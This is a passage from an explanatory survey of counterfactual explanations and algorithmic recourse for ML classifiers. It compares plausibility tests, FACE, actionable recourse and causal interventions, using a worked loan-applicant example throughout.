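Their first test measures how common the pockets are around a factual input. It finds the nearest correctly classified training case of the desired class and draws a ball centred on the input, with that case on its edge. It scatters many random points inside the ball, runs the model on them and groups those in the desired class into clusters linked by short steps. Any cluster that contains the training case is justified. For each remaining cluster, the test searches outwards in shells, each reaching the next-nearest such training case, until the cluster connects to one of these cases or stops growing.

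The researchers ran this test on random forests of 200 trees, trained on four datasets, and on a second type of classifier for one of them. Between 29% and 81% of the cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby. The 81% figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the sampled counterfactual points were unjustified.

A second test checked whether actual methods return counterfactuals in these pockets. It used only high-risk cases, in which at least a quarter of the sampled points were unjustified. Even there, the three methods tested returned justified counterfactuals 94% to 98% of the time on the reoffending data and 84% to 100% of the time on Boston house prices. The lowest figure, 63%, came from a small dataset of iris flowers. Laugel and colleagues conclude, correctly, that existing methods are vulnerable, but cases with a pocket nearby are much more common than counterfactuals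 inside one. They think two of the methods may search further from the factual input and past the pockets, because one also tries to maximise the model's confidence and the other minimises the number of features changed.

A counterfactual can be justified even if it lies in a region of low density. The bank's rule in the loan example has a straight boundary, so all the accepted profiles form a single region. Every valid counterfactual, including the one with a salary of 75 and a balance of 30, therefore connects to any accepted customer whom the rule classified correctly. That counterfactual is justified even though its balance is three standard deviations from the usual one. The test of justification catches artefacts of complicated models, but it gives little indication of whether a person with a given profile is likely to exist.

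### FACE and the path through the data

Poyiadzi and colleagues want a counterfactual to lie in a dense area of the data and to be reachable from the original case through dense areas. They illustrate this with a refused case and four possible counterfactuals, A to D. A is the nearest, and B is well past the decision boundary, so the model is more confident about it, but both lie where data are sparse. C and D are also well past the boundary and lie in dense areas. C is closer than D, but only D is connected to the refused case by an unbroken band of data.

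The researchers prefer D. A is the closest counterfactual, but the data contains no similar cases. C is realistic, but few people in the data fall between it and the refused person, which suggests that it may be hard to reach. In one of their examples, a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. Many people earn that much, but the applicant may first have to acquire more skills.

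Their algorithm, FACE, applies this preference using a graph in which every data point is a node. It joins two nodes if they are no more than a set distance apart. Users can also forbid particular steps between nodes, such as a change of sex or a fall in age.

Each link then gets a weight that depends on its length and on the density halfway along it. In the researchers' experiments this was

weight = −log(density at the midpoint) × length.

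A short link through a sparse area can therefore have a greater weight than a long detour through a dense one. If the density estimate is 0.01, a link of length 1 has a weight of about 4.6. Three links of length 1 through an area with a density of 0.5 have a combined weight of about 2.1, so FACE selects the detour although it is three times as long. Two other versions of FACE infer density from the spacing of neighbouring points instead of estimating it directly.

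Next, FACE selects the possible destinations, which are data points of the desired class where the density exceeds one threshold and the model's confidence exceeds another. In the experiments, the confidence threshold was 75%. Finally, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight to any of these destinations and returns both the route and its destination.

FACE's results depend heavily on its settings. On an artificial dataset with two features, strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser ones gave what the researchers considered a good one, and still looser ones gave a bad one. In one version, the good result came from linking each point to four neighbours up to 0.35 away, and the bad one from linking it to ten neighbours up to 0.80 away. The only other test was on images of handwritten digits, where FACE turned a zero into an eight through a series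 of intermediate zeros. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the suggested routes match how things really change.

That gap matters because the points along a route are usually different people observed at one time. A chain of customers, each with a slightly higher salary and balance than the last, shows that every intermediate profile exists, but not that any customer ever moved from one to the next.

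FACE also returns only existing data points, so its counterfactuals may be farther from the factual input than plausibility requires. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, use the data only to estimate density, then search for a low-weight path anywhere in the space of inputs. On 15 synthetic datasets, their main method found paths with lower total weight than FACE did, even when FACE had the true density and theirs had only an estimate. Its counterfactuals were also closer to the factual input, and its paths usually needed only one intermediate point. They add that FACE's graph would need nearly 80 gigabytes of memory for 100,000 data points.

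### How much closeness plausibility costs

Brughmans and colleagues measured the trade-off on 40 datasets. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each, then used ten methods, including the four versions of NICE, to explain 200 predictions by each model. They ranked the methods on every prediction, with 1 as the best rank. The average results for NICE on the neural networks were as follows.

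| Version of NICE | Rank for closeness | Rank for plausibility (autoencoder) | Rank for plausibility (five nearest cases) | Also valid for the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for closeness | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 69% |
| Optimised for sparsity | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 68% |
| Optimised for plausibility | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81% |
| Real neighbour, unchanged | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94% |

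The versions that do better on closeness do worse on plausibility, and the random forests showed much the same pattern. The last column supports the complaint about unreliable regions, since two models trained on the same data agree more often about a real case than about a point just over one model's boundary. But the ranks show only the order of the methods, not how much further an applicant would have to go. The real neighbour also has a built-in advantage when the test is distance to real cases.

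*CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic data with a known density. Its method trains a random forest to distinguish real cases from artificial ones, uses the forest to make better artificial cases, and repeats this until the forest can no longer distinguish them. The final forest can estimate density and generate counterfactuals. On average, these were more plausible than those of rival methods, including NICE, without large losses in closeness or sparsity. Across all the results, though, more plausible counterfactuals tended to be less close and to change more features.

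Dandl and colleagues return every counterfactual that no other candidate beats on every criterion, much like the rows of the loan table above, and leave the choice of trade-off to the user. For a batch of Taiwanese coffee that a model had classed as bad, one suggestion raised only the altitude of cultivation, from 800 to 953 metres. Another moved production to Colombia at 1,736 metres and changed the variety to the one most common there. The second suggestion changes far more, but its changes are consistent with one another.

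In a comparison by Sabu and colleagues on census data, a method called LiCE gave counterfactuals that were both closer and more probable than those of five other methods, including FACE. Its average weighted distance was 1.68, compared with 4.07 for the next best method. LiCE had some advantage on plausibility, because it optimises the same kind of probability that the comparison measures. Still, most of the other methods could evidently have improved on both closeness and plausibility. Differences between methods partly reflect how well each one searches, and the trade-off becomes unavoidable only when a method can no longer improve both.

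The results for PAR itself point the same way. After generating a counterfactual, PAR can run a local search that undoes unnecessary changes. On two of three datasets, this made the counterfactuals both closer and more probable. Only on German credit data was there a trade-off, and it was mild. The average distance fell from 10.5 to 6.0, while the measure of improbability rose from 18.2 to 18.9. (PAR's improbability scores are not comparable with those of the other methods, because they come from a different density model.)

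Requiring plausibility can also reduce the variety of counterfactuals. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight methods on 140 datasets and found that greater diversity came with lower plausibility, especially where features were strongly related. In the loan example, if balances follow salaries closely, plausible profiles form a narrow band with few different ways to cross the boundary inside it.

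### The tests of plausibility disagree

All these measurements depend on the plausibility test used. Brughmans and colleagues ranked the ten methods by four such tests, and the correlations between the rankings were between 0.45 and 0.75. When they ranked the methods by four measures of distance, the correlations were all above 0.9. So the choice of plausibility test considerably affected which methods did well, while the choice of distance measure had little effect, even though it can completely change the advice for one applicant.

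The disagreement is worse for images. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues reran five methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. One of their tests used autoencoders trained on separate classes, and another measured how similar a counterfactual was to real images of the desired class. Across nearly 23,000 counterfactual digits, the correlation between the two tests' scores was 0.01. A third test, Moran's I, measures how much neighbouring pixels resemble each other and can expose unnatural checkerboard patterns. Its correlation with the similarity test was 0.26 for digits and 0.17 for photographs.

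As a result, the same method could rank first on one measure and last on another. One that steers towards a typical example of the desired class had the best average score on the autoencoder test for digits, and the worst on both similarity and Moran's I. The trade-off between plausibility and closeness also differed between datasets. For digits, the method most like Wachter and colleagues' made by far the smallest changes and scored slightly lower than three others on similarity. For photographs, a method designed for plausibility made the smallest changes and had the best scores on similarity and Moran's I. These averages include only successful attempts, and this last method reached the desired class in 27% of attempts on digits and 75% on photographs.

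Although the tests disagree, some are better than others. Dandl and colleagues found that their forest's density estimate had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real case. Distance can mislead because a point may be close to one stray case and still lie in a largely empty area. But even a perfect density estimate would measure plausibility only for those who define plausibility as density. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) includes a score with no direct connection to density, which checks whether two independently trained classifiers agree on the counterfactual's class. None of these tests measures what people find believable.

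A claim that a counterfactual is plausible is incomplete without the test and threshold used. This is a serious weakness. Closeness has a similar one, since a counterfactual is closest only under a particular distance measure. But anyone can recompute a distance from two profiles, while most tests of plausibility also require the data or a second model trained on them.

### Applicants who are already unusual

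Every density threshold excludes some real people. If balances follow a bell curve around the usual balance for each salary, about 5% of the bank's customers are more than two standard deviations from it. A plausibility test with its threshold at that distance would class their profiles as unrealistic.

A second applicant also earns $75,000 but has saved $29,000. This applicant's score is 220, so another $1,000 in savings would be enough, but the test rules out the resulting combination of a $75,000 salary and a $30,000 balance. The closest plausible counterfactual is again a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000, which means that an exceptionally careful saver would need a pay rise of $5,000. The saver's present profile, at 2.6 standard deviations, is already outside the plausible set, so the test requires a change that brings them closer to the majority.

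Using the density of the desired class can make this worse. If a bank has rarely lent to some group, few accepted customers resemble its members, so a profile typical of the group will have a low density among accepted cases. The test then favours counterfactuals in which the applicant looks more like the people the bank has preferred in the past. This follows from how the test works, but the trade-off studies do not show how large the effect is because they report averages over all cases.

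Some of the methods could reduce the problem. Dandl and colleagues' forest can estimate density with certain features held fixed, so it can compare an applicant with people of the same age and occupation, for example, rather than with everyone. PAR uses accepted profiles near the applicant's own. When Sabu and colleagues removed this information, the generator's preferences among possible changes shifted substantially on all three datasets. The local information therefore affects the advice, but the result doesn't show that it improves the advice for unusual applicants.

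Neither remedy helps the careful saver much, because the unusual feature is the one that needs to change. A limit that depended on the person would help more. If the test allowed any profile no more unusual than the applicant's current one, the saver would need $2,000 more in salary and $600 more in savings, a distance of 2.6 instead of 5. That is still more than the $1,000 in savings that the bank's rule requires. Dandl and colleagues question whether counterfactuals should always stay close to the data, since some changes of class may require going beyond it.

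## The case for actionable counterfactuals

The careful saver needs $1,000 more in savings to get a loan. Someone in that position cares whether they can save the money, and has little reason to care how common the resulting profile would be. Advocates of actionable counterfactuals therefore search only among changes that the person can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, go further and argue that everyone should have such a change available to them in areas such as lending and hiring.

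### The ability to change a decision

An applicant without recourse will get the same refusal every time they apply, as long as the lender uses the model. Ustun and colleagues object that this leaves people unable to influence a decision that affects their livelihood.

A transparent model can still leave people without recourse. If a bank publishes a rule that it lends only to people under 50, a woman of 60 can understand the rule and still have no way to get a loan. Other causes are harder to spot. Everyone may have recourse at one approval threshold, while some people have none at a stricter one. Recourse may also be possible in theory but unrealistic, for example if an applicant who earns $50,000 would have to earn $1 million to be approved.

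Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano add a philosophical argument, which *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises and then criticises. The argument is that people make long-term plans that depend on other plans, and can do this only if they know which steps lead to which outcomes. Someone who hopes to buy a home in three years needs to know now what would get them the mortgage.

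### Action sets and costs

Write a for an action, meaning a list of changes to the features, so that x₀ + a is the input that results. The action set A(x₀) contains every action open to a person whose current input is x₀. The problem becomes:

minimise cost(a; x₀) over all actions a in A(x₀) for which f(x₀ + a) = y′.

Whoever builds the explanation defines an action set, which specifies the allowed changes to each feature. Some features, such as age, are immutable and cannot change. Others are conditionally immutable, meaning they can change from some values but not from others. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot lose it. Education level can only increase. Other features have bounds, such as the number of low-spending months in the past six, which must be a whole number from 0 to 6. The builder can also add rules that link features, such as allowing only one feature in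 a group to change.

Some of these limits are ethical judgements. People can marry or divorce, but Ustun and colleagues list marital status among the features a lender should not treat as actionable.

The bounds largely determine who has recourse. In a linear model, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, everyone has recourse if at least one actionable feature affects the score and has no upper or lower limit. If every feature is bounded and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues advise setting the bounds loosely to avoid wrongly declaring that a person has no options. Unrealistic actions then remain in the set, but their high values under the cost function should make them easy to notice.

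The cost function ranks the allowed actions. It only has to give doing nothing a cost of zero and never give a larger change a lower cost than a smaller one. Ustun and colleagues base their cost functions on percentiles. If half the bank's customers earn less than $75,000 and 80% earn less than $100,000, a raise from $75,000 to $100,000 is a shift of 30 percentiles, or 0.30. Their "maximum percentile shift" defines an action's cost as the largest such shift in any one feature.

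The percentile shift can differ greatly from the distance. Suppose a second customer earns $300,000, which puts them at the 99th percentile, and another $25,000 would move them to the 99.2nd. The distance is the same as for the first customer, but the percentile shift is only 0.002, so the second rise has almost no cost. An alternative cost function corrects for this by using the share of people who earn more than the customer. The cost is the logarithm of the factor by which that share shrinks. For the first customer, the share falls from 50% to 20%, a cost of log 2.5, or about 0.92. For the second, it falls from 1% to 0.8%, a cost of log 1.25, or about 0.22. Under this function, moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th costs over six times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

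Percentile costs do not depend on the units of measurement, but like the MAD they measure how people differ rather than how hard a change is for one person. A one-percentile rise in salary also counts as being as hard to achieve as a one-percentile rise in savings, unless an expert adjusts the weights.

### A cheapest action or a proof that none exists

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each actionable feature, the builder lists a grid of allowed changes, including no change, and calculates the cost of each in advance. Each allowed change has a switch set to 0 or 1, and exactly one switch per feature must be 1. The model's score after the selected changes must reach the threshold for the desired output. A solver then searches for the combination of switches with the lowest total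 cost.

The solver returns either the easiest action or a proof that no allowed action works. In the paper's experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. A coarse grid can make the easiest action look slightly harder than it is. But the solver will still find recourse if it exists, as long as the grid includes both ends of each feature's range, because a linear score is always highest at one end or the other.

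This approach can prove that no allowed action would work, whereas a search that gets stuck, or that considers only profiles in the training data, may miss an action that would have worked. Ustun and colleagues could give such proofs only for linear models. Exact solvers for other models can use the same kind of limits on what may change, as Karimi and colleagues showed when they held people's ages fixed in MACE.

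In the loan example, suppose that rent and childcare use up everything the applicant might save, so that they cannot raise the balance directly. Their salary then has to reach $100,000, a rise of a third. If they can also raise their salary by no more than 20%, the most they can earn is $90,000, and their best possible score is

$90,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $215,000.

That is $10,000 too low, and every other allowed action gives a lower score, so the applicant has no recourse. The closest counterfactual under unweighted L1 is still a balance of $30,000, and the bank would still have lent to someone with that balance. An applicant told only this would not know that nothing they can do within these limits will get them the loan.

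| What the applicant can change | Best score ($000) | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, without limit | no maximum | salary to $100,000 |
| Salary, by up to 20% | 215 | none |
| Salary, by up to 20%, and balance, by up to $2,000 | 225 | salary to $90,000 and balance to $27,000 |

As the last row shows, the applicant does have recourse if they can save just $2,000. The proof that they have none is mathematically certain only for the assumed action set, which depends on a guess about how much they can save.

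### Flipsets and the credit-scoring experiments

A person may prefer to choose among several actions. Ustun and colleagues call a list of them a flipset, because each item would flip the model's output. They find the easiest action, rule out changing that same combination of features again, and search for the next one, repeating until the list is long enough or no combination is left. With no limits on either feature, the loan applicant's flipset might include a salary of $100,000, a balance of $30,000, or both a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. They suggest that US lenders could include flipsets in the notices they must send after refusing credit.

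The researchers tested their tools on three sets of credit data. The first covered 30,000 credit card customers and 16 features, and was used to predict who would miss a payment. They trained nine versions of a linear model, increasing the penalty that pushed the model to use fewer features. With weak penalties, everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, fewer people did, and the median cost for those who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Prediction error hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that people were losing recourse.

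The researchers repeated the audit with different action sets and traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They propose replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

The second experiment used data on 150,000 borrowers to predict financial distress. The researchers trained one model on 112,500 of them and another on the same people without the 14,380 under 35, since young adults are often missing from credit data. They set both models to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A 28-year-old whom both models turned down had four ways to get approved under the first and one under the second.

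One change listed in that flipset under the first model was to go from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. The model had learned a positive weight for this kind of lateness, and the researchers had marked every feature except age and number of dependants as actionable, so the program correctly found that paying a bill two months late would help. The list also included reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to none, although nobody can undo a late payment. In the first experiment, the same researchers had treated records of overdue payments as immutable. The solver finds the best action in whatever set it is given, and even the people who proposed the method found it hard to specify a sensible set.

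The third dataset described 1,000 German borrowers. The model did not use gender, but the difficulty of recourse could still differ between men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk.

### Realistic but out of reach, and the reverse

As the visa and insurance examples showed, plausibility and actionability are independent. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age, and who would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger. A 57-year-old with the same finances is a realistic customer, but the applicant cannot become younger.

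The reverse can happen in the loan example to an applicant who earns $25,000 and whose action set allows savings to rise without limit. This applicant needs a savings balance of $40,000, which is 13 standard deviations above the usual $7,500 for that salary. The action set permits the increase, but there may be no customer in the country with that salary and balance.

A target this rare suggests that the action set is too permissive, because if people on that salary could easily save $40,000, some of them would have done so. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) notes that researchers have used plausibility as a proxy when they do not know how features affect one another. But plausibility is a poor substitute for an action set. A plausibility test would accept the 57-year-old's profile as a target for the 65-year-old and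 reject the careful saver's extra $1,000.

### An action is not a reason

Ustun and colleagues state that the actions they find do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction. They present recourse as a policy goal separate from explanation. A problem arises when a lender offers an actionable counterfactual as the explanation for its decision.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give their 65-year-old a second counterfactual: with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan. This is true, and the applicant might be able to make both changes, but it hides that age weighed most in the decision, which the applicant might want to challenge. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, had already warned that such advice could mislead people into thinking that the outcome had depended on things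 under their control.

Advice about what the applicant should do also moves responsibility from the bank to the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountain walls instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but it would be an absurd explanation of why the fire spread.

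They add that a single decision may have thousands of counterfactuals. A company can search them for one that suits it, much as a researcher can try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They call this "explanation hacking" and think the demand for actionable, personally tailored counterfactuals makes it more likely. They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding.

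These arguments are convincing against giving people only an actionable counterfactual. They are much weaker against recourse itself, since the bank could tell the applicant both that age counted heavily and that paying off debt would help. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that understanding also helps people plan, because it is useful to know which options are closed. That is true, but the 65-year-old who learns only about the effect of age will not find out that paying off debt would help.

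Their alternative is also less definite than the method they criticise. They leave the problem of identifying the main reasons for a decision to later research, and suggest closeness to the decision boundary as one guide. In their example, the closest counterfactual happens to change the most influential feature. But in the loan example, the closest counterfactual changes either the salary or the balance, depending on the distance measure, so it cannot show which mattered more.

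### What the lender does not know

Barocas and colleagues also doubt that actionable counterfactuals work as advice, because a model's features often don't match the actions people take. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a rise, working longer hours or finding a new job, and a new job would also reset the applicant's length of employment. The best advice can also depend on time. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job for another six months. If getting the pay rise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait. If they need the money now and have a better-paid job offer, the explanation should mention income.

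It is just as hard to measure how difficult each change would be for an applicant. Based on their data, one lender might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Lenders also don't know about the rest of an applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be worse off following advice to stay. But if the lender mentions only income and debt, an applicant may change jobs without knowing that length of employment counts.

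Even a correct target can mislead. A model might score people with two to four years in their current job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target ends up worse off. Lenders also usually set an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting the loan. Advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may not explain how to qualify for a cheap one, and a lender could choose whichever target earns it the most.

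The obvious remedy is for the lender to learn more about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because giving people more control would require the lender to invade their privacy and decide what is best for them.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether missing information of this kind does any harm. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had been rejected. They saw the student's ratings in four skills and an explanation of the rejection, then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable so that the student could reapply successfully as soon as possible. The explanation was either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a list of the skills that had influenced the decision most. The algorithm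 that generated the explanations had no access to the timetable, so following its advice sometimes took three semesters when a two-semester route existed.

Both kinds of explanation led to similar rates of success. But when the advice clashed with the timetable, participants who saw a counterfactual chose slower routes. Many concentrated on getting the student accepted and paid less attention to speed. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate above that for reason codes, but the routes were still slower when advice and timetable clashed. The task was artificial, and the participants were planning for imaginary students. Still, the result supports Barocas and colleagues' point that a precise instruction can distract people from better options that only they can see.

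### Asking the applicant

A flipset answers part of this criticism, since the applicant can choose the easiest item and the lender doesn't have to know which one it is. Ustun and colleagues also accept that people may unknowingly change a feature the list doesn't mention. They suggest naming the features that must stay the same, or recommending actions with some margin. But each extra option in a flipset reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret, and a short list may contain nothing that suits a particular person.

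Other researchers try to learn the person's own costs. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, give the example of a customer who has just fallen ill and has high medical bills. Advice to cut monthly spending might suit the average customer but not this one, and nothing in the bank's records would show why. They measure the quality of advice by its regret:

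regret = true cost of the recommended plan − true cost of the best plan for that person.

Suppose that each extra $1,000 of salary takes the loan applicant one unit of effort and each extra $1,000 of savings takes two. Raising the salary by $25,000 takes 25 units, and raising the savings by $5,000 takes 10. If the bank recommends the salary increase, the regret is 25 − 10 = 15 units.

Their system, PEAR, shows people a small set of plans, typically two to four, and has them choose the one they prefer, because few people can put numbers on their effort. It starts with a probability distribution over how much effort different changes might take the person, updates it after each answer, and selects the next set of plans to make the answer as informative as possible. The effort a step takes can also depend on earlier steps. For example, a degree may make it easier to get a better-paid job. In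 tests on synthetic and real datasets, a handful of answers led to plans that took up to 50% less effort than those from methods that ignore differences in effort between people. *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) also involves the user in producing the recourse.

The best evidence from real people comes from Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In a pilot study, 20 online workers chose between pairs of changes that would reverse an imaginary loan refusal. One option in each pair was closer by ordinary distance, and the other was easier according to weights the researchers had set. Participants chose the supposedly easier option only 36% of the time, and their comments explained why. One person found the loan amount the easiest thing to change, and another found it the hardest.

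The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first session, each person made 25 such choices, which the researchers used to fit a statistical model of how reluctant that person was to change each feature. In the second, each person saw up to 15 new pairs in which their personal weights favored one option and ordinary distance favored the other. People chose the option their weights favored 80% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly preferred the closer one. Barocas and colleagues were therefore right that developers guess badly, but asking people questions for an hour removed much of the problem.

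The interviews also produced evidence for personal limits. The interviewer increased a change that someone had accepted in steps until they switched to the alternative or rejected both. For instance, a person might accept a rise in monthly income from $5,000 to $8,000, but not to $8,500. These limits are in effect a personal action set, and the weights are a personal cost function. Together, they predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. However, the participants were recruited largely through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and they were imagining a refusal. Preferring to earn more also doesn't show that a person can get a pay rise.

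Answering all these questions takes effort, and people may not want to tell a lender about their lives. Galwaduge and Samarabandu's method starts from partial information and requests further details in order of how much each would add to the explanation, relative to the applicant's effort and loss of privacy in providing it. On seven datasets, it needed substantially fewer details than earlier methods, with similar accuracy. But these details are inputs to the model, so the method reduces what the lender has to ask about finances without revealing anything about childcare.

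Personalised advice can also look unfair. *Fair Recourse for All* describes two people with comparable finances, one of whom is told they need $10,000 more in salary and the other that they need a co-signer and a better credit score. The paper treats this difference as a sign of bias, but in personalised recourse it may be what the two people asked for. Someone checking for discrimination would need to know each person's stated limits to tell bias from personalisation, and should also compare how much effort the advice demands from each group.

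Even an applicant who answers every question has to trust the lender to use the answers well. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders disclose how they generate their explanations, and that lawmakers consider a duty to act in the applicant's interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client. They also recommend following refused applicants over time to find out what those who later succeeded did. Such records would replace some of the guesses in an action set with evidence.

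## The case for recommending causal interventions

An action set lists what an applicant can change, but the methods that use it assume that changing one feature doesn't affect the others. In practice, a pay rise may lead to larger savings. Karimi and colleagues argue that even an actionable counterfactual therefore describes only a target profile, not how to reach it, and an applicant who acts on it may end up with a different profile.

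Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, uses a failed exam to illustrate the gap between a counterfactual and useful advice. A student answers five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly and fails, but would have passed by choosing A for question 3 and B for question 6. This counterfactual is true but little help for a resit the following week, for which the student would do better to revise derivatives and integrals.

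### How advice goes wrong when features are linked

According to Karimi and colleagues, anyone who turns a counterfactual into advice assumes that a person who makes the listed changes will end up with the listed profile, and that a more distant profile always takes more effort to reach. Both assumptions can be false when features are linked.

In one example, an agricultural team wants a better rice harvest and mainly has to choose where to put the paddy. A counterfactual may recommend higher ground, assuming everything else stays the same. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the team could move uphill and find that the predicted yield is no better.

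Pay rises can fall short in the same way. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. Suppose an applicant is $500 a month short. If their spending stays the same, a rise of $500 is enough. If they spend 60 cents of every extra dollar, they need a rise of $1,250, and if they spend all of it, no rise will be enough.

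### The structural causal model and the three steps

To predict such effects, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that give each feature as a function of the features that cause it and of unobserved factors. In the loan example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, the equations are

salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂.

U₁ and U₂ stand for the unobserved factors. U₂ is specific to each person and might reflect thrift or an inheritance. The equations have a direction. Salary helps determine the balance, but a gift that increases the balance does not change the salary. A causal graph shows these relationships as arrows from causes to effects. A feature's descendants are the features it affects, directly or through others.

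An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value. In the model, this replaces the feature's own equation and leaves the other equations as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for working out what an intervention would do to one particular person, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still uses them. For a pay rise of $10,000, they go as follows:

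1. Infer the unobserved factors from the applicant's current features. The balance is 25 and 0.3 × 75 is 22.5, so U₂ = 2.5.
2. Replace the equation for the feature that changes. The salary is now 85.
3. Recompute the other features. The balance is now 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28.

The new score is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225, which is exactly enough. If the balance had stayed at $25,000, the applicant would have needed a $25,000 raise. A smaller raise is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the score directly and another $1.50 through savings.

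The first step tailors the answer to this applicant. They have $2,500 more in the bank than is usual for their salary, and the calculation assumes that this difference will stay the same after the pay rise.

### A mechanism or only a correlation

The figure of 0.3 also appeared in the case for plausibility, where the balances of the bank's customers scattered around 0.3 times their salaries. That pattern is enough for a plausibility test, but causal advice also depends on the assumption that a pay rise causes savings to increase.

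The pattern could also arise because people from wealthy families tend to earn more and receive larger gifts. In that case, a $10,000 salary increase would leave the balance at $25,000, the score would be $210,000, and the bank would refuse the loan again. The bank cannot tell which explanation is right from customer records that show only salaries and balances.

A salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 was also the closest plausible counterfactual when the limit was one standard deviation. Treated as a target, that profile requires two changes, with a total distance of 13. But if a pay rise leads to the extra $3,000 in savings, the person only has to change their salary, and the balance follows without a separate change. Beretta generalizes this into a rule that the effort of an action depends on the causes a person changes, not on the effects that follow.

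Karimi and colleagues' explanation for the equation, that home-seekers save 30% of their salary, is also somewhat doubtful. Taken literally, it means someone on $75,000 would save $22,500 a year, and so would have the missing $5,000 in under three months without a pay rise. The equation links a balance, which builds up over years, to a single year's salary and leaves out time. Beretta argues that recourse methods should include time because actions take time to have effects.

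Even a correct equation may stop holding after an intervention. The calculation assumes that an intervention leaves all the other mechanisms intact, but Beretta gives biological examples where this fails, such as a virus that adapts to a vaccine. An applicant who gets the pay rise by moving to an expensive city may no longer save 30 cents of each extra dollar.

### When a plain counterfactual is enough

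Karimi and colleagues prove that changing exactly the features that differ in a counterfactual, by the amounts listed, is in general certain to give a person the counterfactual profile if and only if none of those features has a descendant.

The proof follows what happens to the features that nobody acts on. When the unobserved factors simply add to the rest of the equation, as U₂ does, each such feature becomes

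new value = old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes),

where f is the part of its equation that depends on its causes. If the changed features affect nothing else, the causes of every other feature keep their old values. The last two terms cancel, and the person reaches exactly the profile that the model accepts. If a changed feature does have a descendant, the descendant will usually change as well. The person then ends up with some other profile, for which nobody has checked the model's output. (The proof sets aside rare cases in which a cause changes but its effect happens to stay the same.)

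In the loan example, the balance has no descendants, so the advice to save $5,000 works as it stands. But the balance is a descendant of the salary, so an applicant who raises their salary to $100,000 will also see their balance grow to $32,500, which gives a score of $262,500. They get the loan, but their pay rise is two and a half times as large as necessary. Without the guarantee, applicants may waste effort, as this one does, or fail to get the loan, like the applicant whose spending rises with income.

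People could restore the guarantee by holding every affected feature at its old value. Here the applicant would have to spend the extra savings as they came in, which would be absurd. In other cases, holding the features fixed would take effort that the cost function ignores.

### The minimal-intervention problem

Karimi and colleagues propose to search for the cheapest action whose full consequences change the model's output. Write x(a) for the profile that the three steps give after action a. The problem is:

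minimise cost(a; x₀) over all actions a in A(x₀) for which f(x(a)) = y′.

In the causal problem, we search over actions and count only the effort of acting, whereas in the closest-point problem we search over profiles and measure how far away each one is. The causal problem differs from Ustun and colleagues' recourse problem only in replacing x₀ + a with x(a). If no feature affects any other, these two problems are the same.

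When the causal model is correct, the solution is certain to work. It also requires no more effort than any allowed action read off a counterfactual, because all such actions were among the candidates.

The recommended action still depends on the cost function. Measured in dollars, the applicant's lowest-cost action is to save $5,000 rather than get a $10,000 pay rise. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range, which makes the cost of the pay rise about half that of the saving.

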